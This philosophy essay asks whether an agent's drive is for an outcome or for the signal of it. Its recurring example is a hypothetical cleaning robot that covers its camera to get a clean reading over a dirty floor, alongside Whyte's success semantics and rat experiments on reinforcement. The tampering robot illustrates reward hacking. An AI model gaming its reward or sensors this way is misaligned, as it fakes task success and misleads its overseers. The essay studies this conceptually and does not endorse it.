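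The rest of the table counts further against the clean floor as the content of the drive. The value of covering the camera rises exactly as the value of cleaning did, from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, because the update contains no term for the floor and only the signal reinforces behaviour in this robot. One evening of cleaning with a broken sensor then halves the value of cleaning, and the robot comes to prefer covering the camera. After a repair, it would take two more successful evenings of cleaning (0.6875, then about 0.84) before cleaning was ahead again.

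Adding reinforcement closes a gap in the original argument for the signal verdict. One robot has a second switch, on its brush, that also turns the drive off after ten minutes without dust. Judged by quieting alone, its drive had the content "the floor is clean or the sensor reads clean". If the sensor is broken and the floor is spotless, the brush switch turns the drive off, but the reward is still 0 and the value of cleaning drops from 0.75 to 0.375. The clean floor quiets the drive without reinforcing anything, so "the floor is clean" drops out of the content and only "the sensor reads clean" remains.

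The added condition also gives a reason, which Russell's theory lacked, to identify the drive's content with the reading rather than with the later pulse in the wire or the switch. In this robot, the reading is the last cause that both turns the drive off and reinforces behaviour. After the reading, the causal chain splits into one branch that runs through the pulse to the switch and another that runs through the reward to the update. An engineer who sends the pulse by hand turns the drive off but reinforces nothing, while one who writes a 1 into the reward program's output makes the last action more likely but leaves the drive running.

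How far this helps depends on how the agent is wired. If the reward number itself flipped the switch, it would be the last link that both quiets the drive and reinforces behaviour, and the drive would be about the number. In a machine like Metoyer's simulated agents, there is no fork between quieting and reinforcing, because the reward for relief equals the fall in total drive. Anything that lowers the drive earns reward, including a reset that supplies nothing the needs were for. Under the update above, one reset from a total drive of 0.75 would raise the value of resetting from 0 to 0.375. For a creature that learned this way, a painless punch that removed its hunger would be as reinforcing as a meal. Whyte's condition therefore excludes the punch only for agents in which reinforcement depends on something other than the drive's going away. Chandler's formal version, on which the end of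 the desire itself reinforces behaviour, fits Metoyer's agents but not the cleaning robot. The looser phrase "in a way that reinforces" covers both.

The account needs a technical repair before it can apply to a well-trained robot. After ten good evenings the value of cleaning is about 0.999, and another clean reading adds only about 0.0005. At a value of exactly 1 it would add nothing. Taken literally, Whyte's condition would then imply that the robot's drive loses its content as the robot gets good at its job. The sensible fix is to compare what happens after a clean reading with what would have happened without one. A clean reading keeps the value at 1, and a dirty one would have cut it to 0.5, so the clean reading still makes cleaning more likely than it would otherwise have been.

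### Whyte's two counterexamples

Whyte thought that his condition, as it stands, was neither necessary nor sufficient, and gave a case against each half.

In one example, a shopper wants some cherries, and somebody slips a bag of them into her handbag while she is looking the other way. She now has what she wanted, but she doesn't know it, so she goes on wanting cherries and is no more likely to repeat anything she did. An outcome can therefore fulfil a basic desire without producing the satisfaction that reinforces behaviour.

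In the other case, she wants to eat genuine cherries, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, but cannot tell them from good imitations. A trader sells her imitations, and when she eats them, the desire goes away and she becomes more inclined to buy from that trader again. So a desire can be satisfied, and the behaviour reinforced, without the desire being fulfilled. Shojaeenejad (2017) gives the same kind of example in *Success Semantics*, using a fake chocolate that has the taste, smell and crunch of a real one.

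These cases parallel the robot's. The cherries in the handbag correspond to a clean floor under a broken sensor: in both, the outcome is there but the agent carries on. The imitation cherries correspond to the cloth. If the pattern does not show that the shopper wanted to *think* she had cherries, or wanted anything that tasted like a cherry, it cannot by itself show that the robot wanted a clean reading.

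But we have other evidence of what the shopper wants. She has a reason for preferring genuine cherries, and if she heard about the imitations she would be annoyed and find another trader. Nothing in the signal-quieted robot could provide such evidence. Even if it also had a dust gauge showing that the floor under the cloth was filthy, its drive would stay off and the value of covering the camera would still go up. The counterexamples work because we are already sure what the person wants, whereas what the robot wants is in dispute.

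### Better perception

Whyte responded that a basic desire is for whatever would give reinforcing satisfaction under normal conditions. A shopper who can't tell genuine cherries from fakes, or can't notice a full handbag, is not in normal conditions.

The account then depends on what "normal" means, and Whyte saw two ways to get it wrong. If normal conditions are just those in which all and only the things a desire is for make it go away, the account is circular. If they are the usual conditions, they can include conditions that cause error. In a draughty office where the cloth blew over the lens four nights out of five, a covered camera would count as normal.

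His own proposal was that *D* is a basic desire for *O* if *O* would quiet *D* in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to *O*, and would still do so however much the agent's perception improved. If the shopper had a sharper palate, she would notice the imitations and they would stop satisfying her. She would also notice the bag of cherries at once if her senses were sharper in general, and getting them would satisfy her after all.

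This works well for the belief-quieted robot, whose drive turns off only when it judges the floor clean. When such a robot is ill-informed, it is in the shopper's position, since a cloth over its camera that it hasn't noticed quiets its drive and brings a reward of 1. With better perception, it would notice the cloth. The covered camera may still bring the reward, but it would no longer quiet the drive, so a clean reading over a dirty floor fails the test. A clean floor passes as long as the sensor that computes the reward is working. If that sensor broke and the robot's perception improved everywhere else, a clean floor would quiet the drive but earn nothing, and a strict reader of Whyte might conclude that the drive is for a clean floor that the sensor registers. Even on that reading, a robot that covered its own camera would not be getting what it wanted.

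The signal-quieted robot is different because its sensor both detects dirt and controls when the drive stops and the reward arrives. If the sensor counts as part of the robot's perception, improving perception means improving the sensor until it reads clean when, and only when, the floor is clean. A clean floor would then quiet the drive and reinforce behaviour, and a cloth over the lens would do neither. If the sensor is not part of its perception, better perception would let the robot see the cloth, but the covered lens would still turn off its drive and give it a reward of 1.

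| Robot | Clean floor, with better perception | Cloth over a dirty floor, with better perception | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-quieted | quiets and reinforces if the reward sensor works | does not quiet | outcome |
| Signal-quieted, sensor counts as perception | quiets and reinforces | neither quiets nor reinforces | outcome |
| Signal-quieted, sensor does not count | quiets and reinforces only if the sensor works | quiets and reinforces | signal |

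A critic might object to the middle row that, with a perfect sensor, the reading would always match the floor and so would pass Whyte's test as well as the floor does. That is true, and the same problem arises for people, since the shopper's belief that she is eating cherries would quiet her desire and reinforce her behaviour however sharp her palate became. Whyte needs to add that the state by which an agent perceives something is not itself a candidate for what the agent wants. For the robot, this requires no assumption beyond those of the middle row, because counting the sensor as perception already makes its reading a state by which the robot perceives the floor.

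The robot's camera should count as part of its perception, at least if the robot also uses it to find the dirt. The shopper's tongue is a similar case. She uses it to identify what she is eating, it also makes eating rewarding, and under Whyte's repair we would improve it without hesitation. If the reward instead comes from a separate ceiling camera that the robot never consults, it is much harder to describe a better ceiling camera as an improvement in what the robot perceives. Reinforcement learning textbooks put the hardware that computes reward in the agent's environment, which favours the signal verdict, but they are a weaker guide here because their reason concerns control rather than perception. The reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The textbooks draw the line in the same place for animals, even though an animal's reward system is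 plainly part of the animal.

### What counts as an improvement

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that Whyte's repair is circular. She argued that to decide whether a change in someone's perception is an improvement, we have to assume something about what the person wants, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's dirt sensor, which reads clean when a cloth covers the lens, with one that does not. The new sensor is better if the robot's drive is for a clean floor, but if the drive is for a clean reading, nothing was wrong with the old sensor and the new one only makes clean readings harder to get. Calling the replacement an improvement therefore seems to assume that the drive is for a clean floor.

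Whyte could reply by defining an improvement as a greater ability to respond differently to different states of the world. The old sensor sorts every picture into "clean" or "dirty", and a new one might add a third category, "covered". The new sensor makes a distinction that the old one missed, and anybody can check this without assuming anything about what the robot wants. This definition makes the circularity much less obvious than Hattiangadi suggests.

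But the circle returns when we ask which distinctions matter. Whyte's condition covers *any* improvement in telling things apart, and people could in principle learn to tell one subatomic particle from another. How the shopper would act with that ability seems irrelevant to whether she wants cherries now. Likewise, a camera with enough magnification would find flakes of skin on every floor in the building. If finding them kept the drive on, no floor anyone has ever cleaned would satisfy the robot, so the robot would never have wanted an ordinary clean floor. Counting only relevant improvements, such as telling genuine cherries from imitations or a bare lens from a covered one, brings the circle back in a less visible place, because we call these improvements relevant on the grounds that the shopper wants genuine cherries and the robot wants a clean floor.

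An agent can also tell two things apart without preferring either, as many people do with red and green apples. When the new sensor reports "covered", the engineer still has to decide whether that report turns the drive off and what reward it earns. If it earns 1, the value of covering the camera rises from 0 to 0.5 after one evening, as it did before. If it earns 0, the value stays at 0, even though the robot can detect the same things in both cases. So even a perfectly neutral definition of improvement does not determine what the signal-quieted robot wants, because the extra reading has no effect on the drive unless someone designs it to.

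Another objection is that sharper perception might change the desire instead of revealing it. Suppose the shopper is happy with cherries across a wide range of acidity, but after her palate improves, only cherries of one exact acidity satisfy her. Whyte's condition then implies that she never wanted most of the cherries she used to enjoy. It is more natural to say that she did want them and now wants something narrower. To exclude such cases, Whyte would have to distinguish improvements that change a desire from those that don't, and he cannot do that without already knowing what the desire was for.

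This objection threatens the outcome verdict much more for the signal-quieted robot than for the belief-quieted one. In the signal-quieted robot, the sensor reading stops the drive, so fitting a better sensor changes the conditions under which the drive stops. An engineer who did that could fairly say that the old and new drives are for different things, much as someone who moves a thermostat's set point has changed its target rather than made it better at detecting the old one. In the belief-quieted robot, the judgement that the floor is clean stops the drive. A better camera supplies better evidence for that judgement but doesn't change what stops the drive, so there is good reason to say that the drive stays the same while the robot's perception improves.

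It is also less useful to Whyte, because the verdict depends on the robot's judgement *that the floor is clean*. The content of judgements is part of what success semantics is meant to explain, and the content of basic desires was supposed to be explained first. The shopper's desire has the same problem, since whether a bag of cherries quiets it depends on whether she believes she has them. Shojaeenejad proposes starting instead with immediate desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Having the experience satisfies such a desire whatever the person believes. In the cleaning robot, the closest equivalent to the taste is the clean reading.

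## Animal experiments that separate quieting from reinforcement

On Whyte's account, a basic desire is for whatever would both quiet it and reinforce the behaviour that led there. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists believed that quieting and reinforcing were the same event. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes their drive-reduction theory. According to this theory, hunger or injury causes intense stimulation of the nervous system, and this stimulation is the drive that makes the animal active. A drop in the stimulation strengthens the link between the animal's situation and whatever it has just done, so the animal is more likely to do it again. Olds recalled elsewhere that the theory's defenders answered every counterargument by asking why behaviour had survived if it did not serve to repair the body.

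If the theory were right, something would reinforce behaviour if and only if it quieted a drive. Every animal would resemble Metoyer's simulated agents in this respect, and Whyte's second condition would exclude nothing.

### Current in the brain

The first serious problem for the theory was discovered by accident. Late in 1953, a rat with an electrode in its brain was moving around an open box in Donald Hebb's laboratory. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a mid-1960s review from Olds's laboratory, the experimenter more or less expected the current to be unpleasant and switched it on whenever the rat approached one corner, but the rat kept going back there.

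In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The lever worked for three hours a day and was dead for the next 30 minutes. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the measure was the share of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results for all 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75–92% of periods while the lever worked and 6–21% while it was dead. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate responded in 0% of periods while the lever worked and 21–31% while it was dead, so the current there seems to have deterred them from pressing. Several other sites had only one rat each.

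The septal rats got nothing but current for pressing, so the current was reinforcing. To find out whether it also quieted anything, Olds left rats with the lever for 24 or 48 hours. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as they physically could. One made more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Olds took this to be genuine satiation. So the famous insatiable rats mostly had hypothalamic electrodes, and stimulation in the septal area, where Olds and Milner got their best results, does seem to quiet something.

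A maze experiment counts against one drive-reduction explanation of why the hypothalamic rats never stopped, that each pulse quiets a craving and then starts a new one. Eight hungry rats ran the maze for brain stimulation while seven ran it for food. On the first run of each day, the stimulation group had felt no current since the day before, yet their average time for that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, then 30, then 12. If the last pulse were the only source of the craving, those first runs should have stayed slow.

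In another test, the rats got three pulses of brain stimulation at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other. Olds gradually raised the shock to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

Olds's experiment on eating is the hardest result for the drive-reduction theory to explain. He gave rats regular pulses of current and measured how much they ate in an hour. At points towards the sides of the posterior hypothalamus, the current made them eat more, and rats usually pressed for current at these same electrodes at extremely high rates. Nearer the midline, where the current sometimes reduced eating, they ordinarily pressed much more slowly. If reward were a fall in hunger, they should have pressed faster near the midline than at the sides. But Olds noted that the current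 might have calmed some competing drive and left the rat free to eat, or might have reached separate hunger and reward cells lying side by side, since it could fire cells at least half a millimetre from the electrode.

In the robot argument's terms, hunger is the drive and the current stands in for the signal that food normally produces. The comparison has some support, because hunger made the current more attractive at certain electrodes. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, though only at one strength of current. According to step 2, the signal alone quiets the drive as fully as the signal and the outcome together. But at the sites where current increased eating, it reinforced pressing and left the rat at least as hungry as before, so step 2 looks false of these rats.

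Rats will cross a painful grid for current, but this doesn't show that they were after the current all along. That inference relies on how strongly the current reinforces, so it abandons step 1, which says that a drive is about what quiets it. Dretske's account needs only reinforcement, so it does imply that the rats want the current. Whyte's account implies that the hypothalamic rats have no basic desire for it, because nothing they get makes them stop. This is awkward for Whyte, since an animal that works that hard for something seems to want it. But even if the rats do want the current, it doesn't follow that their hunger was a desire for current, just as skipping dinner to gamble doesn't show that hunger is a desire to gamble.

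Human evidence adds little. By the mid-1960s doctors had implanted electrodes in patients for treatment. The review mentions "extreme euphoria" from some electrodes and pain relief from others, but the patients' reports were not extensive. A patient could also feel euphoric and still be hungry.

The rat experiments show that quieting and reinforcement can occur separately in a working nervous system. They don't show whether the two are separate in a particular robot, because that depends on how the robot is wired. In the signal-quieted robot, someone wired a clean reading to do both.

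### Sweetness without food

Electrical brain stimulation bypasses the senses, so it may have little to do with ordinary reward. Saccharin avoids this problem because it acts through taste. It is sweet, but it passes through the body unchanged and provides no energy. In *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (1950), Sheffield and Roby found that hungry rats learned to get a saccharin solution and kept working for it, although it did nothing to meet their need for food.

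Defenders of drive reduction replied that rats might have learned to like sweetness because sweet things usually contain sugar, so food had often followed the taste. But a learned reward should fade once the food stops coming, just as a dog stops drooling at a bell that is no longer followed by food. Hungry rats kept seeking saccharin. In a later experiment, rats that got it on 165 successive days showed no decline in their preference for it. Sheffield and Roby concluded that the taste was a reward in its own right.

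The saccharin result refutes the claim that only the relief of a bodily need can reinforce behaviour. It does not quite refute the corresponding claim about drives, because a need is a shortage in the body, and a sweet taste might briefly interrupt the drive without relieving that shortage. To show that saccharin reinforces without any quieting, one would have to measure hunger immediately after the taste as well as learning.

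Sweetness alone also seems to be a weaker reward than sweetness with calories. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) compared the two in several tasks in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*. Taste alone was enough to make the animals prefer a solution and drink more of it, but it was much less reinforcing than taste with nutrition. The animals worked harder over time for sucrose but not for sweetness alone.

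Saccharin is like the imitation cherries that fooled Whyte's shopper, except that something in these animals registered the missing calories, even if their sense of taste did not. For the robot argument, the experiments support the idea that a signal without its outcome can reinforce behaviour, but weaken the idea that it does so *as fully* as the real thing. A defender of the signal verdict needs that second idea once reinforcement becomes part of the theory.

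An engineer could build the same pattern into the robot. Suppose a clean reading earned 0.5, and an empty brush at the end of the evening earned another 0.5. With the same learning rule as before, two evenings of cleaning would raise the value of cleaning from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.75. Two evenings of covering the camera while the floor stayed dirty would raise the value of covering it from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.375. The robot would still value covering the camera more than doing nothing, as animals prefer saccharin to water, but it would value cleaning more. A defender of the signal verdict would fairly answer that the robot now has a two-part signal, and that it could fake the second part by jamming its brush. Making a signal harder to fake changes how often the robot will be tempted to fake it, but doesn't settle what the drive is about.

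### Food that bypasses the mouth

Saccharin provides the usual signal of food without the food. Neal Miller and Kessen did the reverse in *Reward Effects of Food via Stomach Fistula Compared with Those of Food via Mouth* (1952). They fitted rats with a tube into the stomach and trained them, when hungry, in a T-shaped maze where one arm led to milk and the other to salt water. Rats that received the milk through the tube learned to choose the milk side, although they never tasted it. Rats that drank the milk learned faster. In a companion study that year, with Berkun, they tested how much milk rats would drink after being fed. Milk through the tube reduced the rats' hunger, and milk by mouth reduced it more.

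As in the broken-sensor case, the rats got the outcome without its normal signal. The signal-quieted robot keeps sweeping a clean floor, but the rats lost some of their appetite. Step 3, that the outcome without the signal does not quiet the drive, is therefore false of them. The milk still had to affect the brain, presumably through the gut and the blood, but it did not need the channel that normally comes first.

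The maze also showed that food in the stomach can reinforce behaviour. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes further evidence from a neglected 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman. Hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, and immediately afterwards Holman put liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer the flavour that had preceded the food.

Food in the stomach therefore meets both of Whyte's conditions. In the robot with a second switch on its brush, a clean floor without a clean reading met only the first, so the clean floor was not part of the drive's content. By the same test, food is part of the content of a rat's hunger even when the rat cannot taste it. Taste also matters, since rats that drank milk by mouth became less hungry and learned the maze faster than rats that had milk put directly into the stomach, but the hunger does not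 seem to be for taste alone.

### Learning what food is worth

All of these experiments treat hunger as something that food acts on, but hunger also acts on behaviour. In a series of experiments, Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others found that becoming hungry is often not enough to make a rat press a lever more, even when it knows that the lever delivers food. The rat first has to find out what the food is worth to it in its new state. They called this incentive learning.

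*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes one of the experiments. Hungry rats learn two actions, one of which earns sugar water and the other dry food. The experimenter then makes the rats thirsty instead of hungry, which should make the sugar water more valuable than the food. But the rats do not favour the action that earned it unless they have previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Neither action produces anything during the test, so the rats cannot learn then that sugar water is better when they are thirsty.

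The same thing happens when hunger goes down. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues taught hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. The well-fed rats did not press detectably less unless they had previously eaten those pellets while well fed. The size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

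Balleine had tried the opposite change in 1992. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food delivered to a tray. When he later tested them hungry, those that had never eaten the food while hungry went to the tray more often but did not press the lever more. Hunger seems to have immediately increased the simple habit of approaching the place where food arrives, but not the action the rats performed to get the food.

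Incentive learning is not always necessary. Rats that learned while thirsty to work for sugar water and salt water favoured the action for sugar water as soon as they were hungry. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth. When the experimenters made them short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went eagerly to that lever the next time it appeared, before they could discover that salt now tasted good. Going to the lever is more like visiting the tray than pressing for food, which may be why it required no incentive learning, but the sugar-water result is harder to explain.

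### Is hunger a desire?

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses incentive learning to argue that desires and basic drives influence action in different ways. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, summarises this argument, which draws on experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, but rejects its conclusion. According to the argument, a rat will press a lever if it desires pellets and knows that the lever delivers them. Hunger and the same knowledge are not enough, since the rat may first have to eat the pellets while hungry. Hunger therefore affects action less directly, by changing what the rat finds rewarding, and the rat's desires change as it experiences those rewards. On this view hunger is a drive, and the rat's desires are for things like pellets and sugar water.

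Timothy Schroeder, who identifies desires with a mechanism for learning from reward, treats hunger as a fleeting desire derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy level steady, which he attributes to the hypothalamus. Butlin counts it as an advantage of his own account that it sharply distinguishes desires from drives, which Schroeder's does not. Matthen objects that if only underived desires bring reward, as Schroeder holds, then a hungry animal is rewarded by its energy level returning to normal and not by eating. But sweets reward rats well before their blood sugar recovers. Sheffield and Roby's saccharin result strengthens the objection, because saccharin produces no such recovery.

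Matthen thinks that hunger is, after all, a basic desire simply to eat. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that the food will restore its energy or make it feel less hungry. He also imagines a creature, like Shaw's insatiable eater, that stays hungry however much it eats, and eats constantly, much as we breathe. Hunger still moves it to eat. If such a creature is possible, step 1 is false even of hunger, which had seemed the best example of a drive whose object is whatever ends it.

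Balleine's results partly support both sides. Without any lesson, hunger sent the rats to the tray, which fits Matthen's picture of the dog and its bowl, but it did not make them press the lever, which is Butlin's point. The dispute is partly over the word "desire", but it matters for the robot because the signal verdict moves from what quiets a drive to what the agent wants. If Butlin is right, the drive and the desire can be different states with different contents. Step 1 might then be true of hunger, in the thin sense that hunger is for whatever ends it, but imply nothing about the rat's desire for pellets.

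The experiments also suggest a way to find out whether a machine has anything like that second state. The rats could learn what pellets were worth to them by eating some for free, and they later pressed the lever more or less as a result, so the value must have belonged to the pellets and not just to the pressing. The cleaning robot stores values only for actions. If an engineer gave it a clean reading for free, the update would raise the value of whatever the robot did last, and the robot would learn nothing about clean readings that it could use in choosing a new action. Such a robot has a drive and some habits. If a desire requires a stored value for an outcome, it has no desires, and the question of whether it wants a clean floor or a clean reading has no answer. That question arises only for a robot that predicts the results of its actions and chooses between those results.

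## Content from belief, action and success

A robot that predicts the results of its actions has something like beliefs, and success semantics is a theory of what such states are about. It also offers a new way to work out what a desire is for. One asks what the agent's actions would achieve if its beliefs were true, rather than what would quiet the desire.

### Ramsey's chicken

Ramsey introduced the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Suppose a chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey allowed that someone might say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. The behaviour is connected with poison because refusing the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, and otherwise the chicken just misses a meal. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions might count as a belief that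 *p* if *p* is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful. The belief is then true if *p*.

Ramsey did not develop the chicken example further, because he was more interested in beliefs that people express in words. Whyte's 1990 paper *Success Semantics* extended the idea to all beliefs and replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. On his principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that when the belief and a desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil the desire. This has to hold for any desire the belief might combine with. A chicken that had the same belief but wanted to fall ill would eat the caterpillars, and it would get what it wanted under the same condition, that the caterpillars were poisonous.

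Most actions depend on several beliefs. Nanay (2013), in *Success Semantics: The Sequel*, uses the example of fetching cookies from a cupboard. This succeeds only if the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, so the truth of either belief alone doesn't guarantee success. The usual answer treats beliefs like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the cookies also helps to cause other actions, such as telling a visitor where to look, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them.

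A harder problem, raised by Robert Brandom, is that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true, for example because somebody has locked the cupboard. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing is in their way, and in this case that belief is false. Nanay objects that people can act without believing this. They only need to lack the belief that something *is* in the way, and they often try things they aren't sure will work. Whyte could define the extra belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if true, but that would make it trivial that true beliefs guarantee success.

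Dokic and Engel proposed that someone who acts successfully implicitly knows that no obstacle was present. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, replies that this attributes a belief about obstacles only to people who succeed, while Whyte's theory requires people who fail to have a false belief. Nanay proposes a weaker theory, on which an accurate representation only has to make success more likely, and applies it only to the simple states that directly guide movement.

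Hidden obstacles are especially difficult in the cleaning robot's case, because we can't tell whether it has succeeded until we know what its drive is for. Suppose it correctly believes that there is dust in the corner and that sweeping will remove it. It sweeps the floor clean, unaware that a fault makes its sensor read "dirty". The robot has succeeded if its drive is for a clean floor, but if the drive is for a clean reading, it has failed, and the fault is an obstacle like the lock on the cupboard.

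### Two principles and a circle

Whyte's parallel principle for desires, alongside his principle for beliefs, is that a desire's content is whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. Robert Stalnaker had proposed much the same view in 1984. On this view, as worded in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about in a world where one's beliefs, "whatever they are", were true.

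This principle works well for desires that go unsatisfied. Someone who walks to an empty fridge counts as wanting milk, because the walk would have led to milk if the fridge had contained what they thought it did. The people who searched for the elixir of life all failed, but they would have obtained it if their recipes had been right. The desired result doesn't have to end the desire, so the principle can also cover a wish about what happens after one's death.

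The trouble comes from using both principles together. Suppose two internal states, *B* and *D*, jointly cause the robot to sweep. If *B* is the belief that sweeping makes the floor clean and *D* is the desire for a clean floor, both principles hold, because sweeping fulfils *D* if *B* is true. They also hold if *B* is the belief that sweeping makes the sensor read clean and *D* is the desire for a clean reading, or if *B* is the belief that sweeping wakes the caretaker's cat and *D* is the desire for the cat to be awake.

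The principles constrain the contents of beliefs and desires jointly, much as *x* + *y* = 10 constrains *x* and *y* without determining either. Observing more of the robot's behaviour adds equations but doesn't determine any of the unknowns. If we swap "the floor is clean" with "the sensor reads clean" throughout the robot's beliefs and desires, all the equations still hold.

Dokic and Engel think the circle is harmless as long as we have independent evidence of what the agent believes or wants. Shojaeenejad replies that this reduces success semantics to a rule for attributing beliefs and desires, when it was meant to explain what it is to have them. Another defence is to define beliefs and desires together, as two kinds of state that jointly cause behaviour which gives states of one kind a property *F* whenever states of the other kind have a property *T*. Shojaeenejad finds this too thin,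 because it doesn't even explain why *T* should be truth and *F* fulfilment, and not the other way round.

The theory therefore needs another way to fix the contents of some desires, just as an equation with two unknowns can be solved for one only when the other is known. Whyte started from basic desires, whose contents he took to depend on reinforcing satisfaction.

### Three robots and a cloth

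If we assume for now that we already know what a robot believes, we can use the desire principle to find out what its drive is for. For example, three robots might each have a dirty floor, an active drive and a cloth within reach.

The abstaining robot knows that hanging the cloth over its camera would make the sensor read clean within a minute and leave the floor dirty. It sweeps instead, although sweeping takes an hour. If its drive were for a clean reading, we would expect it to use the cloth. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) make a similar argument in *Getting what you want*. Their example is Millie, who is eating a cookie and wants to drink some milk, but doesn't drink the spoiled milk in the refrigerator. Agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Since Millie is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, she has no desire that drinking just any milk would satisfy.

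Grant and Phillips-Brown hold that Millie does want to drink milk, as she said, but that her desire is satisfied only if she drinks it in certain ways. A defender of the signal verdict could similarly say that the abstaining robot wants a clean reading, but only one that comes from a clean floor. However, a robot with that desire would not get what it wanted by covering its camera, so the defender would have given up the part of the signal verdict that mattered.

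The robot might also have some other reason for leaving the cloth alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do not always try to get what they desire, because they may want something else more. If the robot's designers had punished it for touching the camera, it might want a clean reading and still keep away from the lens. One could test this by letting a draught blow the cloth over the camera. A robot that wanted only clean readings would have no reason to take the cloth off. If the robot does take it off, it gives up a clean reading for a dirty one and an hour of sweeping, which makes sense only if it cares about something besides the reading.

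The tampering robot has the same knowledge, but it covers its camera and parks. Its beliefs are true, and its action brings about a clean reading over a dirty floor. The desire principle therefore implies that its drive is not for a clean floor, and the clean reading is the obvious alternative. Another robot might cover its lens because it mistakenly believes that a black picture makes the dirt disappear. If that belief were true, covering the lens would produce a clean floor, so the desire principle makes the clean floor the object of this robot's drive. Russell's theory can't distinguish these two robots, because the same clean reading ends the sweeping in both.

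But not every disposition reveals a desire. Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and who starts to serve that way because he believes it. Graham Oddie imagined a man with a chip in his brain, planted by a demon, that makes him turn on any radio he believes he can reach. Covering the camera might be a compulsion of this kind, but so might the abstaining robot's sweeping. The examples therefore cast doubt on both verdicts equally.

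The unaware robot has never considered covering its camera. Whenever it sweeps successfully, the floor becomes clean and the sensor reads clean. If it believes that sweeping cleans the floor, the truth of that belief guarantees a clean floor but not a clean reading, since the sensor might be broken. If it believes that sweeping produces a clean reading, the truth of that belief guarantees only the reading. What the robot wants then depends on which of these it believes, and its successes so far fit both beliefs equally well.

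One might instead ask what this robot would do if it learned about the cloth. Suppose it scores each option 1 if the predicted result is the one it values and 0 if not, then subtracts 0.3 for sweeping or 0.1 for covering the camera.

| Option | Score if it values a clean floor | Score if it values a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cover the camera | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

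Before the robot thinks of covering the camera, it compares 0.7 with 0 and sweeps, whether it values a clean floor or a clean reading. Once it knows about the cloth, it will keep sweeping if it values the floor and cover the lens if it values the reading. If the robot's software already contains one of these scoring rules, learning about the cloth reveals which one. Researchers have applied the same idea to AI models by changing what a model believes about its grader.

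But the software may not yet determine what the drive is for. Suppose the robot values an internal label, "clean", and has learned only that sweeping leads to it. Nothing yet determines whether the robot will predict the same label for a covered lens. Its lesson about the cloth might then settle what the drive is for, a question that had no answer before. If so, the robot's behavior after the lesson is poor evidence of what it wanted earlier.

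All three cases assumed that we knew the robots' beliefs. Without that assumption, even our verdict on the abstaining robot is open to doubt. Someone could say that the robot wants a clean reading but believes that covering the camera would clean the floor and leave the sensor reading "dirty". That belief is absurd, but Whyte's two principles don't rule it out, because they fit the robot's behaviour just as well under this description.

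### From basic desires to the rest

Whyte hoped to escape the circle in stages. Basic desires would first give content to the beliefs they combine with, and then those beliefs would give content to the other desires that those beliefs combine with. Chandler argues that the second stage can never begin.

Suppose the robot has a basic drive to recharge its battery and believes the charging dock is by the window. If this belief never combines with any other desire, it cannot give content to any further desire. If it also combines with, say, a desire to keep chairs away from the dock, then the first stage was premature. Whyte's principle defines a belief's truth condition by the fulfilment of *any* desire it might combine with, so we would need to know what the desire about the chairs was for before we could know what the belief was about.

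A defender of Whyte can drop the idea of stages and go back to simultaneous equations. The basic desires supply a few known values, and the other contents are whatever makes all the equations true at once. Chandler's argument shows that nobody can solve the equations one at a time, but it doesn't show that they have no solution. Whether they have only one solution depends on how many basic desires the agent has and how widely it uses the beliefs that serve them.

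Shojaeenejad keeps the stages but changes the principle. Each level of beliefs gets its content from desires of the same level, and each level of desires above the lowest gets its content from the beliefs one level down. A belief's content therefore no longer depends on every desire it might ever serve. The drawback is that low-level beliefs may be less specific than one would expect. If a craving for a cherry-like taste gives content to someone's belief about the fruit in a bowl, the belief will be true if the fruit tastes like cherries, even if it is an imitation. A person who wants genuine cherries would need a further, higher-level belief about whether the fruit is genuine.

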